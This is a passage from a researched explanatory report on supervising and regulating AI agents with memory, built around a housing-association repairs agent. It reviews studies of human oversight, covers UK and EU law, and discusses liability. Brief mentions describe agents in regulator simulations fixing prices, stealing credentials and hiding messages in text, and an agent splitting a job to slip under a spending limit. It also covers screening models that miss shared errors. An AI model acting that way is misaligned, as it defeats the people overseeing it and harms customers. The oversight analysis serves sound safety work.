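An agent can prompt supervision by stopping to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful if they come at the right moments, but Anthropic did not establish that they do. An agent will also not ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed, such as taking a shadow for damp.

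### What a developer's own data cannot show

Anthropic estimates that 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% were irreversible. Claude made these estimates from the context of each call, because privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the data by hand. In checks, Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so Anthropic treats the estimates of involvement as upper limits.

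The share of irreversible actions also depends on the work. A programmer's agent may edit a file 50 times, and each edit can be undone. The booking for flat 12 took seven tool calls and then a message to the tenant, which can't be unsent. So one of the eight actions was irreversible, or 12.5%, about 16 times Anthropic's average.

Human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. This may be because long tasks have more steps to approve, or because experienced people are the ones who delegate them. Agents therefore get less supervision on work where mistakes are harder to spot.

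Usage logs rarely show whether the result was right. If an agent sends a plumber to a leaking pipe, the log records a completed booking, but Anthropic can't see whether the problem returns months later. The logs also omit checks that customers carry out in their own systems, and they don't show whether a trade or data transfer was real or simulated in a test.

Anthropic uses its findings to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since such rules would make its product slower to use. Independent studies also find serious weaknesses in having a person approve every action, but they find weaknesses in the alternatives too.

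### Five ways to supervise

The table applies the main methods to the repairs agent. Most organisations would combine several of them.

| Method | What the officer does | What she can catch | What she is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Agrees to every booking and message | A wrong flat or price, before it takes effect | Mistakes that show only across several steps, and almost anything once she stops reading |
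| Approve a plan | Agrees to the trade, the budget and the order of steps | A plumber where the job needs a leak specialist | Later departures from the plan |
| Watch a live run | Follows the steps on screen and stops the agent | A loop, or the wrong tenant's page | Errors that pass quickly, or that happen while she is on the phone |
| Review afterwards | Checks the finished job and its log | A wrong booking that she can still cancel | Harm already done, such as a disclosure to a neighbour |
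| Have another model screen actions | Writes the rules and handles the cases it flags | Known kinds of risky action, at any hour | Errors that both models make |

### Approving actions, one after another

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Participants decided whether to grant permission by considering the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where the agent was running. They were more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access than allowing access to sensitive data or destructive commands. Time pressure and trust affected how carefully they checked requests.

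This suggests that people can make sensible distinctions, at least when they have time to think. But after dozens of harmless requests, a person may develop approval fatigue and click "yes" without reading the next one. Earlier research found that people pay less attention to browser warnings after seeing them repeatedly, and Salerno and colleagues caution that a run of approvals may reflect tiredness rather than a preference.

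In an experiment by a researcher named Yan, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on a model to review the actions, and some wrote a policy in advance. The written policies blocked less overreach than either of the other methods. But approval did not solve the problem, because people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions during the run.

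Someone can read an approval request and still misunderstand what it permits. The officer may intend the repairs agent to message only flat 12 but give it permission to message every tenant in the block. A refusal is ambiguous too. If she turns down a visit at ten in the morning because the tenant works nights, the agent may propose eleven o'clock with another contractor. Salerno and colleagues recommend separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach. With the second, the officer could rule out all morning visits instead of refusing them one by one.

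### Plans, live monitoring and shortcuts

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, held in July and August 2025, about how they supervise agents in ordinary work. The developers put in much of their effort before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must not delete, discussed plans with it and split large tasks into small ones.

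Few of the developers watched the agent work. Small tasks finished quickly, so a glance was often enough, and a developer who spotted a mistake sometimes found it easier to start again than to correct the agent halfway. Live monitoring might be more useful for a run that lasts an afternoon, but the officer would have to spend that whole time watching.

Developers put most of their checking at the end, where they saved time in ways that other evidence makes look risky:

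- They treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. As Oota and colleagues found, however, agents often depart from their plans.
- They took passing tests as proof that code was correct, although human maintainers often reject code that passes.
- They skimmed summaries and explanations that the agent itself had written.
- They trusted the agent more in areas they knew little about. One developer ran two agents on the same request and took agreement as a sign that both were right.

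Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute these habits to the amount of review required, not to laziness. The agents produce more than people can read, and each correction can change other parts of the work, so the developer has to review everything again. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the researchers' own company, which gave them generous computing budgets and good tools. A housing officer with a smaller budget and no software training would probably find supervising agents harder.

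Checkpoints during a task are a compromise between approving every step and waiting until the end. In another experiment, with 48 people, 81% preferred intermediate checkpoints to a single confirmation at the end. This preference doesn't show that checkpoints improve accuracy, but a checkpoint before the agent sends a message at least gives the officer a chance to change it.

### How well people find errors

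Reviewing a finished job seems easier than supervising a live one, because the reviewer has the whole record and can take her time. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two.

In the first study, participants worked with an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

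The second study compared three ways to summarise an agent's run. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between the three formats, so the comparison is rough. Several people accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, which may help explain the flowchart's low score, since it showed them the process.

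In the third study, the researchers compared the original display with one that combined the checklist and links to the evidence. Each person judged two right and two wrong answers with each version.

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

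The difference in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that, with either display, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers. The new display improved the total only because nobody rejected a right answer, while two people had done so with the old one. Even the time saving could be chance in a sample this small.

The increase in misplaced confidence is the more worrying result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside completed requirements may have contributed to it. They prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly recorded as complete also got a tick. In the repairs service, "emergency confirmed ✓" would make the false claim harder to question. A link to the tenant's message would be better evidence.

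Participants could search the web freely and knew their task was to find errors. An officer with a queue of jobs, most of which she expects to be fine, might do worse. She might also do better because she knows her buildings, whereas the participants had no special knowledge of the aquarium.

### Letting another model check

A second model can read every action and does not get tired. For example, it could send every doubtful emergency claim to an officer. Ordinary code is enough to enforce fixed rules, such as the tenant's calling hours.

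Screening models are most useful for judgments that are hard to write as code, such as whether a message reveals too much about somebody's health. But if both models rely on the same mistaken note in the job history, the screening model has no basis for flagging the error, so it also needs access to the original evidence.

When a model supervises an agent, someone also has to supervise that model. Salerno and colleagues summarise a comparison of five commercial agents, which found that customers often had to choose between burdensome manual approvals and automated decisions by a model, with little insight into how it decided. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* raises the same concern about leading AI developers, whose staff may struggle to verify oversight that is itself done by AI. An officer can keep some check on a screening model by reviewing a random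 sample of the actions it let through, as well as those it flagged.

### Agents that learn when to ask

With fixed settings, an agent asks too often about familiar work and too seldom about new work. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent that adjusts its requests to its user. They first surveyed 21 software engineers, of whom 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones and two wanted to hear from it only when something was risky or unexpected.

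Hedwig keeps hard limits, such as "never write to this folder", in software outside the model. For other actions, it calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of a change, its sensitivity and how often the developer has approved or refused similar ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃

Each x is a feature, each w is its weight, and b is a starting value. The weights change after every decision the developer makes. An action with a high score goes through silently, and one with a medium score goes through with a line in the summary. If the score is low, the agent stops and asks.

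Suppose z starts at 0 for booking a plumber, each approval adds 0.4 to z, and the agent stops asking once the score is above 0.8. The score is 0.77 after three approvals and 0.83 after four, so the agent makes the fifth booking without asking the officer. The score rises by the same amount whether or not she read the bookings she approved.

Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on 11 file changes, using invented histories for a cautious developer and a permissive one. Another model judged that four of the changes needed a check-in with the cautious developer. Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code, given the same preferences in written instructions, asked about only two of the four. The model judged that no change needed a check-in with the permissive developer, but Hedwig still asked four times. Claude Code did not ask.

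Hedwig was safer for one imaginary user and more annoying for the other. The test covered 11 changes and involved no real users, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not that it improves supervision. The developer can inspect and withdraw the permissions Hedwig has learned, so approvals given out of fatigue need not become lasting policy.

### Supervision according to risk

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles, including giving an agent only the access it needs, validating it before deployment, being able to interrupt it, making its actions understandable and keeping human oversight. The contributors add that the evidence is much more mature for some principles than for others.

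In a single deployment, those principles suggest supervising the agent more closely when its actions are riskier or harder to reverse, and giving it more autonomy as it proves reliable. The repairs agent could search the job history freely, book a cheap visit subject to later checks, and need approval for expensive work or a message about somebody's health. If it handled boiler checks well for several months, the officer could stop approving them individually. This uses her attention better than showing her the same approval prompt for every action, but it has three difficulties.

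Deciding when to give an agent more freedom requires a long record of checked work. Even with perfect checking, 50 approvals in a row can't rule out an error in every 17 jobs. If the true error rate is e, the chance of 50 jobs without an error is (1 − e)⁵⁰, which stays above 5% until e reaches about 6%. If the officer catches only 13 errors in 24, as the reviewers did, the error rate that can't be ruled out rises to about 11%. Lowering it to 1% takes around 300 perfectly checked jobs without an error.

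Outcomes, such as whether the boiler still works a month later, are better evidence than approvals because they don't depend on how closely the officer read the booking. She could also order an independent inspection of a few jobs chosen at random. These checks take longer than counting approval clicks, and a three-month trial will miss a leak that returns after four months.

The officer's time is the next constraint. In the third study, people took nearly four minutes on average to judge each answer. At that pace, reviewing 1,000 jobs a month would take over 60 hours. Sorting jobs by risk reduces the load, but somebody has to sort them correctly, and the risk often depends on details. For example, a phone call is harmless unless it wakes a tenant who works nights. A £500 limit on each booking won't catch a £900 job that the agent splits into two, so she also needs a limit on the total for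 each flat.

How easily an action can be undone can also be a misleading guide to how much supervision it needs. Saving a note takes little effort and is easy to undo, so it would normally get the lightest supervision, but the mistaken note about damp in flat 20 led to an unnecessary treatment. An association should judge a memory by the most serious action that may later depend on it. The agent could save "tenant prefers email" without asking, while a diagnosis would need a source and a confidence level, as well as an inspection before it could justify any spending.

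Memory also weakens the idea of earned autonomy because the agent keeps changing after it passes the assessment. Suppose the association assesses it in June and relaxes the approvals. In December, memory consolidation adds a rule that stains in one block usually come from the shared riser. The model, tools and permissions are the same, but the agent now treats new leaks differently, and the June results don't cover that behaviour.

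The association could keep a set of past jobs with known outcomes and rerun the agent on them whenever its memory changes substantially. Anthropic's dreaming feature makes this practical when memory is consolidated, because the new memory store stays separate until the developer attaches it. Notes the agent writes during ordinary work take effect immediately, so the officer could require approval again for any job where the agent relies on an unconfirmed diagnosis, even if it has booked that kind of job correctly a hundred times.

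## What do laws and regulators require of agents that remember and act?

The UK has no statute written for AI agents, so its regulators apply the laws they already enforce. A business that runs an agent has to treat customers fairly, protect personal data and get permission before offering financial services, as it would if its staff did the same work. The European Union has a general AI law that covers agents but has no separate rules for them. Documents written specifically for agents, such as those from Singapore and the United States, are voluntary.

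### How UK regulators prepared for Muse

Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026. LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* reports that Muse can send emails, fill in forms, shop and book travel, and that its partners include Sainsbury's, Trainline and easyJet. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that people had downloaded the agent more than 10 million times since its American launch in September.

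Four regulators share responsibility for such a product. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial services, the Information Commission (ICO) enforces data protection law, and Ofcom regulates communications and online safety. They coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

The forum had published *The Future of Agentic AI* in March. According to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), the paper describes simulations in which agents fixed prices, stole other users' credentials and hid messages in ordinary text. In April the forum wrote in a blog post that autonomous systems were blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026).

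On 30 October the regulators issued a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing rules apply to personal agents. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) quotes its central point, that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it". The regulators ask businesses to consider how consumers will know that an agent is acting for them, give it permission and correct a mistake, and how businesses will disclose commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations.

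On 16 November, eight days before Meta's Muse launched, the DRCF (2026) published a letter from the four regulators to the Chancellor and three other ministers. In it, the regulators ask firms to approach them early, meet the legal requirements before launch, and check later product changes against those requirements, according to The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026) quotes their complaint that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators".

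### What Meta changed and what it agreed to

The competition, data protection and financial regulators all published statements to coincide with the launch.

| Regulator | Main requirement | Meta's position at launch | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | Clear information, easy control and fair terms | Changed its UK terms | A review of how Muse works in practice |
| ICO | People can understand and control how Muse uses their data | Agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting | Guidance on agents in spring 2027 |
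| FCA | Authorisation for any regulated financial activity | No access to bank balances, investments or mortgage details | Banking connections, if Meta obtains any licences it needs |

The CMA (2026) expects an agent's marketing and terms to match its actual behaviour. When a user is choosing whether to give an agent more access or autonomy, the supplier has to explain the consequences. The terms should not surprise anyone about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

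*Meta's Muse AI shopper* (Media Drum World, 2026), citing WIRED, reports that Meta's revised terms commit it to "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse, but also warn that Muse may give inaccurate answers or fail to complete an action as intended. The two clauses are compatible because Meta promises to run the service carefully and does not guarantee the result. A customer who receives the wrong order would therefore have to show that Meta had been careless. That is difficult from outside because, as the CMA points out, suppliers of agents always know far more than their customers about how the product works.

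The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) describes Meta's reporting scheme as a way to scrutinise the technology and users' feedback as the product develops. The scheme is voluntary, but Meta must still comply with data protection law.

The FCA set out its position in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* lists activities that may need authorisation, including payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and advice. Whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its agent does, even if the company calls itself a technology provider.

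Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said Meta declined a joint test in the regulator's sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out new products, Media Drum World reports. Payne said Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before, while such tests usually take weeks or months to plan. Meta replied that it had "engaged constructively" with regulators.

Another agent did go through the sandbox and bought nine small pizzas from Papa John's. Lloyds Bank and the payment company TrueLayer capped its spending per transaction and per month, and it never received the customer's security details. Muse pays with the customer's bank card and asks for approval before a purchase. The spending caps protect better against an expensive mistake because they do not depend on a person reading each request carefully.

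### Why an update can require a new legal assessment

A legal assessment covers what a product did at the time. The Legal 500 explains that an update can change the result by opening a new source of data, adding a new action or reducing human oversight, even if the product's purpose stays the same. For instance, an assistant that explains household spending may later recommend loans, which could be credit broking. According to the law firm Ashurst, an agent that gathers information from several websites for its user could count as a regulated search service. Its provider would then have duties to protect users from illegal content such as fraud.

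The repairs agent could run into similar questions:

| Update | Legal question |
|---|---|
| Suggests a loan to a tenant who has to pay for damage | Does this count as credit broking? |
| Searches a tenant's inbox for old repair quotes | What justifies processing messages from other people? |
| Ranks repairs by urgency without an officer's review | Is this a significant automated decision, which the tenant can ask a person to reconsider? |
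| Shows tenants offers from many contractors' websites | Does the agent now include a search service? |

The FCA plans to assess agentic products continuously for this reason, according to The Paypers. But persistent memory makes "product change" hard to define. Memory consolidation can alter how the agent treats tenants even when the supplier has released nothing, so a review triggered only by a new version would miss the change.

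### What data protection law asks of memory

The housing association decides why the repairs agent keeps information and how the agent uses it, so the association is the "controller" in data protection law and has the main legal duties. A company that hosts the memory store on the association's instructions is usually a "processor", with fewer duties. The company that offers a consumer product such as Muse is normally a controller itself.

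UK and EU law require a controller to collect personal data for a specified purpose and to keep no more than that purpose needs. The tenant in flat 12 mentioned her asthma so that the association would treat damp as urgent. The association cannot tell the neighbour upstairs about it just because doing so would help the agent arrange access. Health information also needs an extra legal justification, which is a good reason to store "treat damp as urgent" instead of the diagnosis. For scheduling, "no calls before noon" is enough and reveals less than "works nights".

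The information must also be accurate, and the association must delete it once there is no longer a reason to keep it. These rules apply to the agent's conclusions as well as to facts. If the agent infers from three leaks that a tenant leaves her bath running and records this, the note is personal data about her, even though she never supplied it.

She can ask for a copy of her data, which the association must normally provide within a month. The association needs to look through the notes, transcripts, photographs and logs, and needs identifiers that connect them, because a vector search for her name can miss entries.

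If she then corrects an entry, the association has to find the conclusions the agent drew from it. It also has to tell anyone who received the incorrect version, such as a contractor, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Her right to erasure has limits, so the association could delete the asthma note but keep the leak repair record if it needs it to defend a legal claim.

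An agent's memory also contains information about people who never chose to use the agent. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads someone's contacts to send invitations. Multimodal input adds to the problem, since a photograph of a ceiling may show a child in a mirror and a voice message may include a visitor talking. These people have the same rights as the tenant, but they can hardly use them if they don't know the agent has their data. The association generally has to inform them, unless this would take disproportionate effort. It is easier to crop the photograph to the stain and delete the recording once the agent has noted the fault.

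Malcolm, who works for the ICO, acknowledges that agents raise new questions about how the law applies. Permissions that change during use can create security risks, and people may approve something without understanding what it allows. Until the ICO publishes its guidance, the association has to interpret those parts of the law itself. The ICO recommends that consumers check whether an agent's memory can be switched off, edited or deleted.

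### Why weights are harder to erase than records

Deleting a database entry leaves the other entries unchanged, and a search can confirm that the deleted entry is gone. A neural network's weights contain no separate entry to delete for a training example, because each example changes many weights and affects how later examples change them.

A model with one weight is enough to show the problem. Suppose the weight starts at 0.2, and the loss is its squared distance from a target. Each training step moves the weight by a tenth of the gradient, so it covers a fifth of the distance to the target. The first tenant's record has a target of 1 and the second's has a target of 0:

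- With both records, the weight goes from 0.2 to 0.36 and then to 0.288.
- With only the second record, it goes from 0.2 to 0.16.
- Subtracting the first record's change of 0.16 from 0.288 gives 0.128, which is not the weight the model would have had without that record.

The subtraction fails because the first record made the second change larger. Removing the first record exactly means training again without it, which is easy with one weight but far too expensive for a leading model every time somebody asks for erasure.

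Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the weights until the model stops producing the information, but it is hard to prove that no other question would bring it out. An output filter is simpler still, but it leaves the information in the weights. If each customer has a separate adapter, the provider can delete that adapter, although this also removes everything useful it had learned about the customer.

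Regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so a person's rights would apply to its inputs and outputs. That December the European Data Protection Board, which represents authorities across the EU, took a stricter view. Under its Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant, which regulators must judge case by case. An association can mostly avoid the dispute by keeping tenants' data in an external store and out of training.

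### How the EU AI Act applies to an agent

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. An agent can come under both sets of rules. Its supplier is then responsible for the system, and a company such as OpenAI is responsible for the underlying model.

If an association in Dublin ran the repairs agent, booking plumbers would probably not make it a high-risk system. It would probably become high-risk if a public authority used it to decide who qualifies for housing assistance. An agent that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit would probably be high-risk too. A general-purpose agent can easily move into a high-risk use, because an officer can give it a new task in a sentence. A deployer that changes an agent's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of a provider.

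Those duties include risk management, automatic logs and a design that lets people oversee the system. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months and assign competent people to supervise the system. Some provisions are directly relevant to memory. If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions, as happened when the repairs agent treated its own booking as evidence of damp. Changes that result from learning do not require a new assessment if the provider described them in advance. The Act does not specify whether adding notes to an external store counts as learning.

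Most of these duties do not yet apply. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's bans on practices such as harmful manipulation have applied since February 2025. Since August 2026, providers have also had to design any system that deals directly with people to make clear that it is AI, unless this is obvious.

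Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models to meet duties that include keeping technical documentation and giving information to developers who build on the model. Providers of the most capable models have further duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can add other models and can consider their autonomy and the tools they can use when it decides, so a model's ability to act as an agent can affect its legal status.

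In 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the definition of an AI system, banned practices and general-purpose models. None is specifically about agents, so deployers have to work out their duties from general rules.

### Frameworks written for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority made the most direct attempt at a text on governing agents in January 2026, with its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. In security guidance summarised in Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, American and allied cyber agencies recommend minimal access, close monitoring, phased deployment and human approval for high-risk actions.

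In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for agents' security, identity and ability to work together. Industry has moved faster on the technical side. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* notes that the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation now manages the Model Context Protocol and that Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents on different platforms communicate. In Congress, Senator Mark Warner planned a discussion draft on agents, according to Schwartz, a reporter at The Information.

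The Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide group of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on "Privacy-protective agentic AI" in the week Muse reached the UK. The ICO co-sponsored the resolution, and Malcolm links it to the demand that developers build privacy into agents from the start and be able to show that they comply.

| Text | Legal force |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with later dates for high-risk duties |
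| UK regulators' statements and letter | Not laws themselves, but they explain laws that bind |
| Global Privacy Assembly resolution | Not binding |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary |
| Cyber agencies' guidance | Voluntary |
| NIST standards | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
| Warner's discussion draft | None unless Congress passes a law |

### Who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake?

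An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. Responsibility has to fall on the developer, the deployer, the user or some combination of them.

The law is clearest when a business deploys its own agent. CMA guidance from March 2026 makes a retailer responsible for its agent even if another company built it, according to a summary by the consumer group Which? that Media Drum World cites. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal similarly rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a refund.

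For a housing association, the laws on repairs matter at least as much as rules about AI. Since October 2025, social landlords in England have had to investigate significant damp and mould hazards within 10 working days. If the agent mislabels a tenant's photograph of mould as "shadow, no action", the association can miss that deadline, and it could not defend itself by blaming the model.

Responsibility is less settled when the agent belongs to the customer. If Muse orders the wrong boiler part, the shop has delivered what was ordered, Meta has promised only reasonable care, and the customer may have approved the purchase. Media Drum World suggests that this approval would make it harder for the customer to deny responsibility for the mistake. British credit card customers can normally claim from the card company for faulty purchases that cost between £100 and £30,000, but Which? says it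 is not yet known whether that protection would cover purchases through an AI platform. TrueLayer's Simoneschi said existing buyer protection would apply if an agent ordered the wrong product, though his company benefits when people trust such payments.

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. English law partly supports this view. A tenant has no contract with the company that trained the model, and negligence law rarely compensates people for purely financial losses. The EU has closed part of the gap with a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026 and takes into account a product's ability to keep learning. The directive lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data without proving carelessness, but it would not cover a purely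 financial loss such as the cost of an unnecessary plumber.

Regulators say existing law already applies, and the CMA can cite recent enforcement. Slaughter and May's *CMA Announces Three More Consumer Protection Settlements* (2026) reports about £12 million in fines and 20 investigations since the CMA gained direct powers to enforce consumer law in April 2025. AI products are among the CMA's new priorities, but its first eight cases were about online pricing, so they don't show how it would treat a mistake by an agent. The regulators' position is convincing for deployers, whose duties don't depend on the technology they use, but much weaker for developers and for purchases by a customer's own agent.

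Some officials accept that the law may have to change. According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Nikhil Rathi, who heads the FCA, told Parliament in October that he was not asking for new powers, but that the boundary of regulation may eventually need to move because tools that give general financial information currently fall outside it. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Notebook From Paris* (2026) describes a consumer policy forum in Paris where officials from Europe, Indonesia and Argentina discussed new, targeted rules for AI. Loosemore complains that the UK government has published no position on how citizens' agents should use public services, where a mistake can do more harm than a wrong grocery order.

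Disputes will be even harder to resolve when both sides use agents. The DRCF's research on consumers, which Lewis Silkin summarises, found that responsibility is harder to establish when several agents are involved, and some respondents wanted traceable logs of what each one did. Suppose a tenant asks Muse to "get the leak looked at soon", Muse describes it to the association's agent as an emergency, and that agent orders a £400 night call-out. The tenant never claimed there was an emergency, and the association's agent acted reasonably on what it received. To decide who pays, the parties would need both the tenant's original words and the message between the agents, but the association's log would contain only the message.

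## What should an organisation settle before it deploys such a system?

An organisation should first find out which step limits how much work it finishes, because an agent that speeds up a different step may add very little output. It then has to decide which tasks to give the agent, what the agent may perceive, remember and do, where people will check its work, how to undo its mistakes and when to test it again. Good evidence supports the first point, at least for software, but most advice on the rest is expert judgement.

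### Faster tasks and finished work

In May and June 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people about AI in their organisations. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% reported any benefit to their organisation's operating earnings, about the same as in 2025.

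These are people's own estimates, and the 37% includes anyone who reported a benefit, however small, so it could have stayed the same even if the total benefit grew. But the share who credited AI with at least 5% of earnings and called its effect significant also stayed flat, at about 6%. Nearly three-quarters of that group had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. The group has only 92 people, though, and successful firms may find it easier to pay for a redesign.

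*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on a software company's records for 802 developers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it takes effect. The company reached the target in the tenth month.

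| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of changes with a written human comment rose only from about eight to nine per developer per month. The share of changes that developers had to reverse did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, although that measure would miss slower damage. Spending per pull request on the main AI tool rose more than tenfold in nine months.

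The company did not assign AI tools at random. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46. They consider the company an unusually favourable case because it had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in newer code but by only 12% in older code, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. A housing association with a 20-year-old booking system should probably expect a gain closer to 12%.

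Reduced review of AI-written code may not be universal. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, where people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

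In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers. Adopting three generations of AI tools led developers to save 180% more code changes, work on 50% more projects and make 30% more software releases. App stores received more new apps, but people's total use of new apps did not rise.

Their explanation is that each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. A simplified version of their model is:

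Y = (½ · A⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Y is finished output, A is the work arriving from the AI-assisted stage, and H is human effort at the next stage. All three start at 1. The exponents follow from Demirer and colleagues' estimate of how poorly A and H substitute for each other (an elasticity of 0.25), while the equal weights are an assumption. If H stays the same, raising A by 180%, to 2.8, raises output by 24%, and no increase in A would raise output by more than 26%.

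The repairs service may be limited by its number of leak specialists. If they can make 40 visits a week, an agent that prepares 80 bookings a week instead of 40 lengthens the queue without increasing the number of repairs. The agent could still help by sending the right trade first time, because preventing a wasted visit frees a place for another tenant.

### Which tasks, and which inputs

Before a trial starts, the association should record how many repairs it finishes, what they cost and how many faults return. Without those figures it can count the agent's bookings but can't tell whether tenants are better off.

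Boiler checks and searches of the job history make good first tasks because they are frequent and an officer can verify the results. Leak diagnosis could follow once the agent has done well on past leaks. Reports of gas, water near electrical fittings or possible asbestos should go straight to a person, even if the agent handles them well in tests, because a single failure could kill somebody.

An input is worth accepting if it leads to better decisions. The association could run the agent on 100 past jobs with and without the tenants' photographs. Suppose it picks the right trade 70 times without them and 82 times with them, and a wasted visit costs £60. Photographs would then save an average of £7.20 a job, far more than the tokens cost. A similar trial might show that voice messages help with noisy boilers but not with dripping taps. Live video uses many more tokens and records more of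 people's homes, so the association could leave it out until a trial shows that photographs are not enough. The agent does not need to generate pictures.

### What the agent may remember, and for how long

The periods below are illustrations, and no study has established the best ones.

| Information | What the agent stores | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Completed repair | Date, contractor, finding and result | When the association no longer needs it for repairs or legal claims |
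| Tenant works nights | "No calls before noon" | After a year, unless she confirms it |
| Tenant has asthma | "Treat damp as urgent" | When she moves out or asks for its removal |
| Agent's own diagnosis | "Possible damp, not inspected", with a link to the photograph | After 60 days without an inspection |
| Photograph | A copy cropped to the fault | Six months after a successful repair |

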